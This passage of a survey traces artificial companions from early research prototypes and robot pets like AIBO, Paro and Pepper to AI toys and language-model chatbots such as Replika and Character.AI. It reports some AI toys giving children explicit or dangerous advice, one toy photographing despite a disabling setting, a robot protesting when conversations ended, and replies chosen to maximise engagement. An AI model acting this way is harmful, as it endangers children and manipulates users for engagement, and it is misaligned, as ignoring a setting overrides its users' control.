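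The program also took photographs and the names of friends from the user's Facebook account, and looked up places on Wikipedia. If the user mentioned Paris, it could find the Eiffel Tower on Wikipedia and ask whether the user had seen it, which gave what Wilks called "a plausible illusion of general knowledge". A component called the dialogue manager chose what to say next and allowed either the user or the program to change the subject. The Companion appeared on screen as a talking rabbit.

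Unlike ELIZA, the Senior Companion could combine a stored fact with others to ask a new question. It still fell well short of its purpose, and Wilks described the coherent life story as "not yet achieved".

The other early prototype, the Health and Fitness Companion, did have a body: the Nabaztag, a plastic rabbit from a French company that could move its ears, flash colours and speak over a wireless connection. Engineers at the University of Tampere in Finland adapted it to listen as well. In the sample conversation that Wilks published, the user touches the rabbit with an electronic tag, and it asks when he got up, what he had for breakfast and whether he takes milk and sugar in his coffee. The conversation covered all of the day's meals but little else.

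A team at Oxford built a third Companion, an animated woman called Samuela, who talked with users about their day at work. Crook (2015), who helped develop her, recalls that the system estimated users' moods from their voice and words, then responded with sympathetic expressions and long pieces of advice. He writes that trying to build even a limited social conversation makes it clear why people call conversation an art.

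To find out how people would talk about their photographs with an intelligent machine, the project's researchers had participants speak to a character on a screen while a hidden human operator played the part of the machine. Wilks explained that this let people try talking openly and naturally to a computer about their pictures, which was "not yet technically possible".

The 2010 book *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* also provided little evidence about how owners would react. In a 2011 review, Masthoff complained that most chapters discussed what companions should be like without reporting what users thought of existing ones. She found that the contributors disagreed about what a companion was. Stephen Pulman, for example, did not think it had to be able to hold a conversation.

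### A month with Laura

Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard had already run the kind of trial that Masthoff missed. Reeves and Nass's politeness experiments had each lasted a single session, and Bickmore and Picard wanted to know whether a program could build a relationship over weeks. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), they used "relational agent" to mean any artificial system designed to form a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user. They tested one called Laura, an animated exercise adviser that ran on people's home computers.

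Laura could speak, gesture and change expression, but users answered mainly by choosing phrases from a menu. The researchers had tried speech recognition and language understanding in an earlier project, and concluded that the technology did "not come close" to supporting the social conversation a relationship needs. With menus, they could write a suitable reply to everything a user could say. *Establishing the computer–patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions*, by Bickmore, Gruber and Picard (2005), reports that Laura sometimes invited users to type freely, to keep up the feel of a chat, although the program ignored most of what they typed.

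The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between October and December 2002. The researchers recruited adults who wanted to exercise more, most of them students, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Of the 101 people who started, 91 completed the first week. Thirty-three of those had the relational version of Laura, which greeted them by name, made small talk, joked, sympathised when they felt ill and referred back to earlier conversations. Another 27 had a version that gave the same exercise advice without the social behaviour, and 31 filled in web forms and never saw Laura. All three groups used the system almost every day for 30 days, and the researchers followed up two weeks later.

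| Measure | Relational Laura | Laura without social behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of bond on day 27 (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| How much users liked Laura (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Wish to continue with Laura on day 30 (1 to 4) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Chose "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over "Bye" | 69% | 35% |
| Days a week with over 30 minutes' exercise, at the end of the month | 6.2 | 6.3 |

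Social behaviour made people like Laura more and more willing to continue, and the difference was still present after a month. Most of the differences were small, however. The bond scores differed by about a third of a point, which was statistically significant in a test for an effect in the predicted direction only. The most striking result was the farewell, but users chose it from a menu of two phrases, and picking the friendly one is an easy way to be polite.

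The relationship had no effect on exercise. Among participants who were inactive at the start, those who used either version of Laura exercised more than those who used web forms. But the researchers chose that subgroup only after discovering that many participants were already active, so the finding justifies another trial but isn't reliable on its own.

Users' comments after the trial gave mixed evidence about how long such a relationship can last. Three people in the relational group pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running. Yet most of those interviewed had found the conversations repetitive at some point, even though the researchers had written different dialogue for every day. One user said that by the end they could predict what Laura would say. Participants also knew they would be paid $25 for finishing the trial, so it cannot show how many would have used Laura for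 a month by choice.

Bickmore and Picard were cautious about the future, but they thought a relational agent on a mobile device, "a 'buddy' who is always with you", would be a powerful combination. They had first planned to put Laura on a handheld computer. They also warned that marketers could exploit a program that users trusted, and that people who relied on such a program for their beliefs and emotions could become open to manipulation.

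### How near the technology was

In *Artificial Companions and their Philosophical Challenges*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2007) wrote that the technology was "largely available" and that the question was when, not whether, companions would become ordinary goods. He thought the remaining problems were formidable, though well understood. But Aaron Sloman, who works on both philosophy and artificial intelligence, subtitled his chapter in a 2010 book "It's harder than you think".

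The forecasters had different machines in mind, and Floridi set a low standard for what counted as a companion. He described companions as "the social equivalent of Deep Blue", the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because they could do their job with "the intelligence of a refrigerator". His examples of possible first-generation companions included Paro, a robot seal from Japan, and Primo Puel, a talking doll of which Bandai had sold more than a million since 2000. If these count as companions, the technology was already available, because people were buying it.

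Sloman argued that a companion meant to help people needs to understand the physical world even if it has no body. For example, an old woman might spill her porridge and ask her companion what to do. Suggesting that she scrape it up with a spoon, an example that Masthoff picked out, requires an understanding of how porridge behaves and what a spoon can do. Following a remark about "the mug I used yesterday" requires working out which mug that was. Sloman concluded that a companion made only of software would sometimes need the same ability to see, reason and plan as a household robot, and that nobody yet knew how to build that ability into a machine.

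Both could be right about their own machines. The companion Wilks wanted falls between the two, since it has to hold an open-ended conversation but does not have to do physical tasks such as dealing with porridge. The evidence of the time favours Sloman's caution about such a companion. Bickmore and Picard had replaced free conversation with menus, and in 2008 the COMPANIONS researchers still needed a hidden person to do the talking. Wilks nevertheless agreed with Floridi that the underlying technologies already existed.

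Floridi expected companions to ease loneliness, provide services such as education and health care, and keep people's memories. But unlike everyone else here, he suspected that they would develop mainly into specialised assistants for simple information tasks. He thought people were more likely to use them to socialise with other people than to treat them as friends. He was bolder about companions as memory keepers, asking how long it would be before a program trained on someone's recorded voice, emails and opinions could imitate that person after death.

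### Turkle's warning

Turkle largely agreed with Levy about what people could feel for machines, but disagreed about whether those feelings would be good for people. She told Scientific American in 2008 that a machine offers a lonely person who is afraid of intimacy "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". She saw the appeal of robots as a sign of what people were failing to get from each other.

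Levy and Turkle disagreed most clearly about Anthony, the student in Turkle's own book. Levy thought he needed a better machine, while Turkle thought he needed experiences that would teach him to deal with the complications of human relationships. They had the same disagreement about care for the elderly. Levy said there would not be enough people to provide it, and Turkle replied that there would be if society paid them properly.

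Much of this depends on what people would do without the machine. Levy asked whether a robot that acts as if it loves you is not better than being "lonely and sad and miserable", which assumes that the person would otherwise have nobody. Turkle assumed that a person without a robot might still learn to get on with other people, and that an easy substitute would take away the reason to try. Bickmore and Picard had raised the same concern about their own work. They thought a relational agent might replace human bonds but could also strengthen them, for instance by calling a user's best friend after a run of bad days at work.

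Turkle set out her warning at length in her 2011 book *Alone Together: Why We Expect More from Technology and Less from Each Other*. The first half is about robots and the second about phones and online networks. She argued that people were already emotionally prepared to accept robots as companions, and that doing so would lead them to settle for less from one another. She did not forecast sales figures or dates.

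Her evidence came from years of interviewing children and old people and watching them with machines such as the Furby, AIBO and Paro. This method is good for finding out what a machine means to someone. One interviewee objected to confiding in a machine, asking, "How can I talk about sibling rivalry to something that never had a mother?" Others became deeply involved with much simpler devices. But people who agree to spend time with a researcher and a robot are not a random sample of the population, so her fieldwork could not show how common either reaction was.

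A 2006 paper by three MIT researchers, quoted in The New Atlantis, describes how the director of a nursing home would calm anxious residents by giving them My Real Baby, a robotic doll. She usually took the doll back within an hour because looking after it became too much for the resident. By then it often had oatmeal around its mouth, where the resident had tried to feed it. The doll plainly soothed people, but it also gave them something new to worry about. Observing them with the doll could not show whether an hour with a visitor would have done them more good.

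## Robots sold as companions, 1999–2026

AIBO, Paro and the other machines Turkle studied were commercial products, and many more companion robots have gone on sale since. Several sold out their first batch within minutes or raised millions of dollars from backers. Far fewer were still on sale five years later, and their makers rarely published how many buyers were still using them.

### AIBO and its return

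Sony started selling AIBO, a small plastic robot dog, in June 1999 for ¥250,000 in Japan and $2,500 in the United States. Japanese customers bought the first 3,000 online in about twenty minutes. The dog had a camera in its head, microphones, a touch sensor and 18 motorised joints. It could walk, chase a pink ball and get up after a fall.

AIBO's program kept running scores for several of what Sony called "instincts" and "emotions". These scores and the latest sensor readings determined what the dog did next. A pat on the head after a trick raised the chance that AIBO would repeat it, so two initially identical dogs gradually came to behave differently. The first model communicated through short tunes and lights in its eyes rather than speech, and owners had to guess what it meant, much as they would with a real dog. Later models obeyed spoken commands, but buyers did not expect them to hold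 a conversation.

Sony stopped making AIBO, its robot dog, in 2006 as part of company-wide cost-cutting, after selling about 150,000 in seven years. It stopped repairing them in 2014. A-Fun, a company of former Sony engineers, then kept old dogs working with parts from donated ones. A Buddhist temple in Chiba, near Tokyo, held funerals for the donated dogs before the engineers took them apart, and had held them for about 800 dogs by 2018. Many of the owners had kept their robot for a decade or more and cared what happened to it afterwards, which is good evidence of lasting attachment. But 800 is about half of one per cent of the AIBOs sold, and nobody counted how many other owners put theirs away.

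Sony brought its robot dog back in Japan in January 2018, this time with a cloud service. *Jumpstarting the social robotics market* (Crowe, 2018) reported that Sony had quickly sold 20,000 there and was charging Americans $2,900 for the dog and three years of the service. The new dog could memorise up to 100 faces and respond to voice commands.

Sony sold the current model of its robot dog Aibo in Japan for about eight years. On 25 June 2026 the company said it would stop selling the dog there once stocks ran out, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). American sales continue, and Sony still offers repairs and parts. Sony called the decision part of a review of its business. It has never given total sales for this model, so it is hard to know whether demand had fallen. Kyodo News' *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan* (2026) says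 the owners include old people and people who cannot keep pets.

### Paro

Takanori Shibata, an engineer at a Japanese government research institute, began work on Paro, a robot seal, in 1993. It went on sale in Japan in 2005 and in the United States in 2009, where it cost about $6,000. Sensors under its white fur detect touch, light, sound, temperature and posture. It moves its head and flippers, blinks, cries like a baby seal and can learn to respond to a new name.

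Shibata had also tried a robot cat, but people compared it with real cats and were disappointed. Few people have ever held a seal, so making Paro a seal kept expectations low. Because Paro does not talk, it also cannot give a foolish answer.

Care homes and hospitals have been Paro's main customers, and total sales have been in the thousands. One Paro may comfort dozens of residents in a care home, so its price is easier to justify there than in a single household. Paro's survival is therefore good evidence of demand from institutions but weak evidence that families want one.

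### Pepper and its lists of phrases

SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms and investment company, had much greater ambitions for Pepper, a humanoid 1.2 metres tall with a wheeled base and a tablet on its chest. When SoftBank opened sales to the Japanese public in June 2015, the first 1,000 robots sold out in a minute. Pepper cost ¥198,000, but a monthly service plan and insurance brought the total over three years to more than ¥1 million.

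SoftBank promoted Pepper as a robot that could read emotions, which its software estimated from facial expressions and tone of voice. Its conversation was more limited. With the standard software, an exchange went like this:

1. Cameras and a depth sensor detected someone nearby. Four microphones in the head helped to locate the voice, and Pepper turned to face the speaker.
2. The speech program compared the sound with a list of phrases that a developer had written for that point in the conversation. It picked the closest phrase and gave the match a confidence score.
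3. If the score was high enough, the program found the rule for that phrase and took the reply from it.
4. A speech synthesiser spoke the reply while the motors performed a gesture.
5. The rule could then load a new list of phrases for the person's next answer.

Suppose a developer had Pepper ask "Do you like music?" and listed "yes" and "no" as the possible answers. If a customer gave a sensible answer that was not on the list, such as "Only when I'm driving", Pepper might ask again, stay silent or respond to whichever listed phrase sounded closest. Developers could use an online service to recognise a wider range of speech, but somebody still had to write suitable replies.

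Pepper's way of conversing was close to ELIZA's, but Pepper first had to recognize spoken words over the noise of a shop. The tablet on its chest gave customers another way to answer, though it also left the robot doing little more than talking and holding up a touchscreen.

Reuters reported in 2021 that SoftBank had halted production of its Pepper robot the year before, after making about 27,000. Many of those had gone to shops, banks and other businesses, so the number in homes was lower.

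### Jibo, Kuri and Anki

American companies tried smaller and cheaper robots. The MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal designed Jibo, a tabletop robot with a round screen for a face and a body that swivelled as it talked. Its makers began taking crowdfunding orders in 2014 and promised delivery the following year, but most backers waited until 2017. *Jibo's goodbye* (Meekins, 2019) reports that the company raised $73 million in venture capital and gives the robot's price as $750. *Another social robot bites the dust; is there a viable market?* (Electronics360, 2019) gives $900. The company laid off most of its staff and sold its assets in late 2018.

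Kuri, from the Bosch-owned start-up Mayfield Robotics, cost about $800. It drove around the house, took videos of the family and monitored the home while the owners were out. It answered in beeps instead of words, a sensible way to avoid suggesting that it could hold a conversation. Mayfield still ended production in 2018 and refunded customers' deposits.

In 2016 the San Francisco company Anki released Cozmo, a palm-sized robot that looked like a toy bulldozer and played games with children, for $180. Crowe reported that Anki had sold more than 1.5 million robots by August 2018. That is about ten times as many as Sony sold of the original AIBO, at less than a tenth of the price.

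In October 2018 Anki released Vector, a more ambitious $250 model that it called "the robot to live with". Vector roamed a desk on its own, without a phone to control it. A laser sensor measured the distance to obstacles, other sensors detected the edge of the desk, and a camera let it recognise faces and greet people by name. It made contented noises when its owner stroked the touch panel on its back.

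To talk to Vector, the owner first said "Hey Vector", the only words the robot itself listened for. Vector then recorded what the owner said next and sent the recording over the internet to a server, which turned the speech into text and matched it to one of a fixed set of commands. When the owner asked about the weather, the server returned the forecast, and Vector showed an animation on its screen and read out the temperature in a synthetic voice. To ask about anything else, such as the height of a mountain, the owner had to say "I have a question", wait for a signal and then ask.

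Vector handled each request separately. If an owner asked about the weather in Paris and then said "Would you like to go there?", the second question wasn't on the list of commands, and the server kept no record of the conversation that could have explained what "there" meant. Vector was good at reacting and could seem pleased to see someone, but it couldn't ask them about the job interview they had mentioned that morning.

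Crowe predicted in November 2018 that the novelty of Anki's Vector robot would wear off quickly. He also criticised Anki for describing Vector as a character to live with, when it had presented its earlier robot, Cozmo, only as a toy. Anki ran out of money and closed in April 2019, so Vector had barely six months on the market under its original maker, too short a time to tell whether owners would lose interest as he predicted.

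### What happened after the first weeks

Few researchers have studied robots in homes for longer than a month or two.

One of the larger studies is *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, by Maartje de Graaf, Somaya Ben Allouch and Jan van Dijk (2017). They placed 70 robots in Dutch homes for six months and used questionnaires and interviews to find out why people refused the robot or gave it up. The robot was Karotz, a plastic rabbit that succeeded the Nabaztag used in the COMPANIONS project. It could speak, play the radio, read out news and weather, and move its ears.

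The reasons for stopping changed with time. At first, people needed to enjoy the robot and find it easy to use. Those who continued needed it to be useful. The participants had not bought the rabbits, which probably lowered their use in some ways and raised it in others. Buyers have chosen their robot and may try harder with it, while people in a study may keep using one to oblige the researchers.

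In *How do you play with a robotic toy animal?* (2010), Ylva Fernaeus and colleagues followed six Swedish families for two to ten months. Each had a Pleo, a robot dinosaur with touch sensors and more varied behaviour than most toys of its time. The families named it, stroked it and showed it to visitors, but their interest faded after the first period, and Pleo was then switched off most of the time. They had expected it to develop more than it did. Its battery also lasted only about an hour and took much longer to charge, so they had to plan when to play with it. Six families are too few for a meaningful dropout rate, but the study shows how a family can like a robot and still stop using it.

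People kept using robots for longer when the robots had a practical purpose. In *Robots at Home*, Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal (2008) gave each of 45 people who wanted to lose weight one of three tools for recording what they ate and how much they exercised: a small talking robot, a computer with the same program, or a paper log.

| Method | Average days of use |
|---|---|
| Robot | 50.6 |
| Computer with the same program | 36.2 |
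| Paper log | 26.7 |

The robot's body seems to have kept people interested about two weeks longer than the same program on a screen. But its users stopped using the robot after about seven weeks on average, so this does not show whether a robot can hold people's interest for years. Part of the extra time could also be due to novelty, since far fewer people had used a robot than a computer.

These studies help to explain the novelty effect. At first, the owner of a new robot discovers something every day, but the robot's repertoire is finite, and daily use exhausts it faster than occasional use. Takayuki Kanda and colleagues (2004) recorded an unusually clear example when they left two English-speaking robots in a Japanese school for two weeks, where more than 200 pupils had access to them. Children crowded round the robots in the first days, but most had lost interest by the second week.

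Use of a companion robot falls as its novelty wears off, but not necessarily to zero. How much use remains depends on whether the robot still does something its owner wants, such as keeping a food diary, or whether the owner has become attached to it. A two-week trial mostly measures the effect of novelty.

Users of Laura, the on-screen exercise adviser, also came to find her repetitive, so the novelty effect is not limited to robots. It costs owners more with robots, because they have already paid for the motors and sensors by the time their interest fades.

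### Robots with language models

With language models, developers no longer have to predict what people will say, as they did for Pepper and Vector, because the model can reply to almost anything. The rest of the process is much the same. Microphones pick up the speech, a program turns it into text, a server runs the model, and a synthesiser speaks the answer.

Moxie, a tabletop robot from the Californian company Embodied, was one of the first companion robots to add language models to its scripted activities. It had an animated face and encouraged children aged about five to ten to talk about feelings and practise social skills. Embodied launched it in 2020 at about $1,500 and later cut the price to $799. In December 2024 the company announced that a funding round had failed and that it would close.

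ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is for old people who live alone. It has a lamp-shaped head that turns and lights up, sits beside a separate screen, and does not move around the home. It often speaks first, asking how its owner slept or suggesting a game, which meets one of the conditions Wilks set for a Companion. The company began selling it in 2022 for a fee of about $250 plus a monthly subscription starting at about $30, and added a language model in 2024. New York State's Office for the Aging gave out more than 800. As with Paro, an institution was willing to pay for ElliQ, and the number a state agency distributes is weak evidence of how many old people would buy one.

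The Tokyo company Groove X designed its robot, Lovot, to make sounds but not speak. Lovot rolls towards people who call its name, looks them in the eye and prompts them to pick it up, and it feels slightly warm to hold. It uses AI to recognise each member of the family and respond to their gestures.

Lovot is among the most expensive companion robots for ordinary homes. ASCII.jp's *LOVOT 本体価格改定のお知らせ*, a Groove X press release of September 2026, announced that the price of the standard Lovot 3.0 would rise from ¥577,500 to ¥599,500 on 26 October and to a planned ¥649,000 in January 2027. Groove X blamed the cost of parts, manufacturing and transport. Owners must also pay for a separate running contract.

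That contract gives Groove X an unusually direct way to see which owners have stopped keeping the robot. On its website, LOVOT, the company measures how many owners still live with the robot after about three years by counting contracts still active more than 1,000 days after purchase. This is a much better test than sales, because cancelling is a deliberate decision and continuing costs money. The measure is biased, because people who spend over half a million yen on a robot are probably more committed than most. It also doesn't show how often owners pick the robot up.

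### What owners lost when servers closed

The original AIBO kept working for as long as parts were available, because its program was stored in the robot itself. Cozmo did most of its processing on its owner's phone, so it kept working after its maker closed. Robots that depend on a company's servers can stop working when those servers shut down, even if their hardware is in perfect condition.

The plastic rabbits Nabaztag and Karotz were the first to lose their servers, in 2011 and 2015 respectively, and they stopped working unless their owners could set up a replacement server. In March 2019 Jibo told its owners, in its own voice, that its servers would soon be shut down. The company had written the farewell, which Meekins reprints. It included the line "I've really enjoyed our time together" and ended with the hope that owners would pass on a greeting to the robots of the future. The message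 was considerate, but it also showed how much control the company had over a character that owners thought of as part of the household.

Vector's owners were luckier. Digital Dream Labs bought Anki's assets and sold subscriptions for voice commands, and volunteers wrote free software that let owners run a server at home. But customers who had paid $250 for a finished product now had to pay again or learn to maintain the robot themselves.

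Moxie's closure was harder on its users because they were children. Embodied, the robot's maker, warned that it would stop working without the company's servers and that most owners would get no refund. The company also gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children. Some parents filmed their children crying. Embodied later released OpenMoxie, software that let technically capable families connect the robot to a home computer and their own account with a language-model provider.

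With each closure, owners lost the money they had spent and most of their robot's functions. They might also lose whatever the servers had stored about them, and with it the familiarity that distinguished their robot from a new one. Moxie's owners had no say in this, unlike Danielle Perren, who chose not to reset her Tamagotchi.

### AI toys

Toys with language models are now the cheapest talking companion robots, and they are much more controversial than the robots for adults. In its 2026 tests, the American consumer group PIRG found toys that gave children sexually explicit information or dangerous advice (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). One toy took photographs even though the testers had turned on a setting to prevent it. Some toys explained how to find kitchen knives or light a match (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of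 “Chucky”-Like Incidents*). NBC News got a Contixo plush cat to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail.

Pepper's scripted lines would bore a child, but they were unlikely to include instructions for using matches. A toy that uses a language model can respond to far more, including subjects its maker never considered, and the maker has to block those subjects without knowing how a child will raise them.

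PIRG found that the Miko 3, a small robot for children aged five to ten, had improved. It was less likely than in earlier tests to protest when the testers ended a conversation, and parents could turn off its chatbot. The earlier protests were an easy way to prolong use. They also make any figure for the length of a child's conversations harder to interpret, because a child who feels unable to leave may look like an engaged user.

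On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling children's AI chatbot toys. Within ten days, Amazon had removed toys from Miko, Curio, Ropet and several other brands, though a few remained, according to the campaign group Fairplay. Amazon told PIRG that brands must get its approval before selling such toys. Giella reports that AI companions for adults stayed on sale and that eBay had not taken the same step. Amazon stopped new sales of those toys but did not recall the ones children already had.

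Two American states have gone further by passing temporary bans.

| State | Length of ban | Toys covered | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Four years | Certain AI companion chatbot toys for children under 16 | 1 January 2027 |
| New York | Five years | Certain AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under | 22 February 2027 |

Britain has no such ban, but 52 MPs and peers want the toys taken off sale until their makers can show that they are safe, according to *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026). The two American states are closing part of the US market because of what the robots talk about, just as companies have finally got cheap robots to hold a conversation.

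### Household humanoids

Households can now order NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, for $20,000 or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) reported in July that NEO was due to reach American homes at the end of 2026.

1X sells its NEO robot mainly for chores rather than company, and NEO still needs human help. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported in October that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls the robot. A buyer worried about privacy therefore has to decide whether to let a stranger see into the house. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) credits NEO with sensitive, carefully engineered hands but finds that it cannot yet do everyday chores reliably on its own.

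Chinese companies are also offering humanoid robots as companions. Qiyuan Robotics has announced the Q1, which is 88 centimetres tall, weighs 15 kilograms and fits in a backpack. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) reported in September that deliveries would begin soon. Qiyuan kept the robot small partly to make it safer around children and old people. Tian Hua, the chief executive of its parent company, says personal robots are not "AI toys with large models stuffed into hardware shells", though that description fits competing products.

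Another Chinese firm sells lifelike humanoids, promising unconditional love and loyalty, according to AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026). Levy would have recognised the appeal, and Evans's objection to Levy applies directly to the promise.

### Sales, orders and targets

Headlines about robots often put very different numbers side by side. Some are deliveries to customers, while others are factory output or what a company or government hopes will happen.

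| Robots | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| AIBO, 1999–2006 | about 150,000 | Sales |
| Anki's robots, to August 2018 | over 1.5 million | Sales |
| Pepper, to 2020 | about 27,000 | Production |
| Unitree's humanoids, 2025 | over 6,500 | Production |
| Unitree's humanoids, 2025 | over 5,500 | Deliveries to end customers |
| All humanoids, January–September 2026 | over 38,000 | Shipments for all uses |
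| AI robots in Japan by 2040 | 10 million | Government target |

After inaccurate figures spread online, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree explained that its orders for 2025 were higher than its deliveries (Unitree, 2026). Those deliveries alone make up nearly four-fifths of the roughly 7,000 humanoids in the IFR's worldwide count for that year, so the IFR has probably missed some from other makers. According to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026), institutions and companies bought most of the 7,000 to help develop AI models.

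Shipments have since grown quickly. INFOX.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that more than 38,000 humanoid robots were shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. The two organisations may count shipments differently, so a growth rate calculated from their totals could be wrong. Neither total shows how many humanoids are in homes.

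GROOVE X (2026) compares Japan's target of 10 million robots to one for every ten households. Japan has more than 55 million households, so the ratio is closer to one for every six. The target also covers AI robots in general, not only those for the home.

### Where companion robots stalled

In the United States, the companion robots that stalled were those that cost several hundred dollars and had no purpose more specific than living with a family. Kuri, Jibo and Anki all failed within about a year of each other, and Moxie's maker failed in 2024. Inexpensive robot toys sold in large numbers even before language models, but American sales of AI toys may now fall because of the new restrictions.

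The Japanese market is more mixed. Sony is withdrawing its robot dog, but Lovot has been on sale since 2019 and other companies are releasing smaller, cheaper robots. The Straits Times' *Japan's entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026) describes three of them. Sharp's Poketomo is a palm-sized talking meerkat, Casio's Moflin is a furry pet that becomes more expressive as its owner strokes it, and Yukai Engineering's Mirumi clips to a bag and turns its head when it detects sound or touch.

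Sharp first sold Poketomo in December 2025 and plans to release a second version, with a gruffer personality, a year later. ケータイ Watch's *シャープのAIロボ「ポケとも」第2弾登場、今度は“ぶっきらぼうだけど主想い* (2026) gives its price as ¥49,500 plus at least ¥495 a month, and reports that Sharp will also sell it in Taiwan. Casio's Moflin costs about ¥64,900, according to ASCII.jp's *ピンクでもふもふ！ カシオのAIペット「Moflin」に新色* (2026), and Casio added a new colour in Japan in September and in the United States in October. Companies rarely extend a range that nobody buys, so the new version and colour are some evidence of demand, though weaker evidence than sales figures would be.

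The claim is weakest in China. 钛媒体's *消费级小型机器人卖爆了，6月以来AI陪伴机器人销量同比增长超五成*, citing a state television report of 3 December 2026, says that unit sales of AI companion robots since June were more than 50 per cent higher than a year earlier. The data come from online shopping platforms. Most of the robots use language models. They include plush toys, educational desktop robots and robot dogs, and cost from a few hundred to a few thousand yuan. In June eight government departments called for wider use of companion robots for children and old people.

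Growth of 50 per cent may have started from a small base, since the report gives no number of robots. Its only estimate of market size is $31.2 billion for emotional companion robots worldwide in 2025, which it attributes to the IFR. That figure is not believable. The IFR counted about 600,000 social and educational robots in 2024, so unless sales multiplied the next year, the average companion robot would have cost about $50,000.

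## Software companions and how many people use them, 2014–2026

The language models in the newest companion robots also run in apps and on websites, so people can talk to them without buying a robot. But software companions are older than these models. Microsoft launched Xiaoice, the first to reach a very large public, in China in 2014, the year SoftBank unveiled Pepper.

### Xiaoice and the early Replika

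Microsoft gave Xiaoice the character of a witty, sympathetic eighteen-year-old girl and put it on Chinese social networks and messaging services. Xiaoice mostly reused sentences that people had typed to each other, whereas ELIZA had filled in templates that Weizenbaum wrote. Microsoft collected pairs of messages and replies from online conversations, and later from Xiaoice's own chats, as its developers explain in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Li Zhou and colleagues, 2020).

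If a user wrote that she could not sleep because of him, Xiaoice used the earlier conversation to replace "him" with the name of the person she meant. It then searched for stored messages similar to hers and took the replies to them as candidates. A neural network trained on the same pairs of messages and replies composed more candidates word by word, which helped with subjects that few people had discussed. A ranking program scored every candidate on how well it followed the conversation and suited the user's mood, and Xiaoice sent one of the high-scoring candidates. By 2018 about 70 per cent of the replies came from Xiaoice's own past conversations.

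This gave Xiaoice far more possible replies than Pepper, whose developers had to write every one. But the method can produce inconsistent replies, because a borrowed sentence may contain facts about the person who first typed it. A program can mention a brother one day and describe itself as an only child the next. Microsoft tried to filter out pairs that did not fit the character.

Zhou and colleagues reported that Xiaoice had talked with more than 660 million people since its launch, and that conversations averaged 23 turns. The first figure counts everyone who used it over several years and the second describes single conversations, so neither measures how many people kept coming back.

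Replika began as a memorial to Roman Mazurenko, a young entrepreneur who died in a car accident in Moscow in 2015. His friend Eugenia Kuyda had her San Francisco company, Luka, train a chatbot on his text messages. In 2016 Luka opened the chatbot to the people who had known him, nine years after Floridi asked how long it would be before a program could imitate someone who had died. Luka released Replika to the public in 2017.

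A Replika user names a single character and keeps it. The early app combined scripts by Luka's writers with stored and generated replies. Users could mark each reply as good or bad, and Luka used those votes to train the program that ranked possible replies. From about 2020, language models wrote more of the conversation.

Reuters reported in 2023 that Replika had two million users, of whom 250,000 paid, while Kuyda said in 2024 that it had more than 30 million. The larger number probably includes everyone who ever opened an account, although growth that fast is possible.

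### Characters made of text

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built conversational language models at Google, opened Character.AI in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Replika gave each user one companion, but on Character.AI anyone could create a character by writing a name, a greeting, a description and perhaps some sample lines. The same language model generated the replies whether the character was a detective, an anime heroine or a sympathetic older sister.

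A teenager could now create a companion in a few minutes, which had previously taken a team of engineers. The model could already hold a general conversation, so the description only had to steer it. By 2025 the company reported an audience of about 20 million people a month.

General chatbots soon had the same features. In 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT users write standing instructions for how it should respond. It began adding a memory in 2024, and in April 2025 it extended that memory to earlier conversations in general. In July 2025 xAI added Ani, a flirtatious animated character, to its chatbot Grok. Software companions still differ from general chatbots mainly in their makers' default settings and marketing, and a user can remove much of that difference by typing a paragraph of instructions.

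### One message through a current system

A current software companion can ask its user about a job interview they mentioned that morning, which Anki's Vector could not do. Designs vary between companies, but most process a message roughly as follows.

When a user writes to a software companion, the app sends the message and the user's account number to the company's server. A small program may check the message for signs of danger, such as a plan for suicide. If it finds any, the server handles the message differently.

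The server then searches Mara's memory, a collection of short notes from earlier conversations. The software has turned each note into a long list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same with the new message and finds the notes with the most similar lists. "I didn't get it" would match very little on its own, so a good system also searches with the last few messages. It finds a note from Monday, which records that the user had an interview at the city museum and was nervous about the panel.

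Next, the server combines the company's rules, the description of Mara (dry sense of humour, fond of hiking, never lectures), the note about the museum, the recent conversation and the new message into one text, in that order. From this text, the language model calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. After "I'm sorry about the", it might give "museum" 60 per cent, "job" 25 per cent and "interview" 10 per cent, with thousands of others sharing the rest. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Because the choice is random, the same message can get a different reply the next time.

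After another safety check, the app displays the reply or reads it aloud. A model then writes a new note recording that the user did not get the museum job, and the server saves it for future searches.

The language model keeps nothing between messages, so the server sends it the text of Mara's character and memories each time. If the search misses the note about the interview, Mara seems to have forgotten it. If the company changes the rules or replaces the model, Mara may sound like somebody else even though her notes are the same.

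Companies also train their models to produce replies that people like. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine and colleagues, 2023) describes how the makers of the companion app CHAI also trained a second model to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. The chatbot wrote several replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70 per cent longer. Because a developer can lengthen conversations by choosing different replies, their length is a poor guide to how much somebody wanted company.

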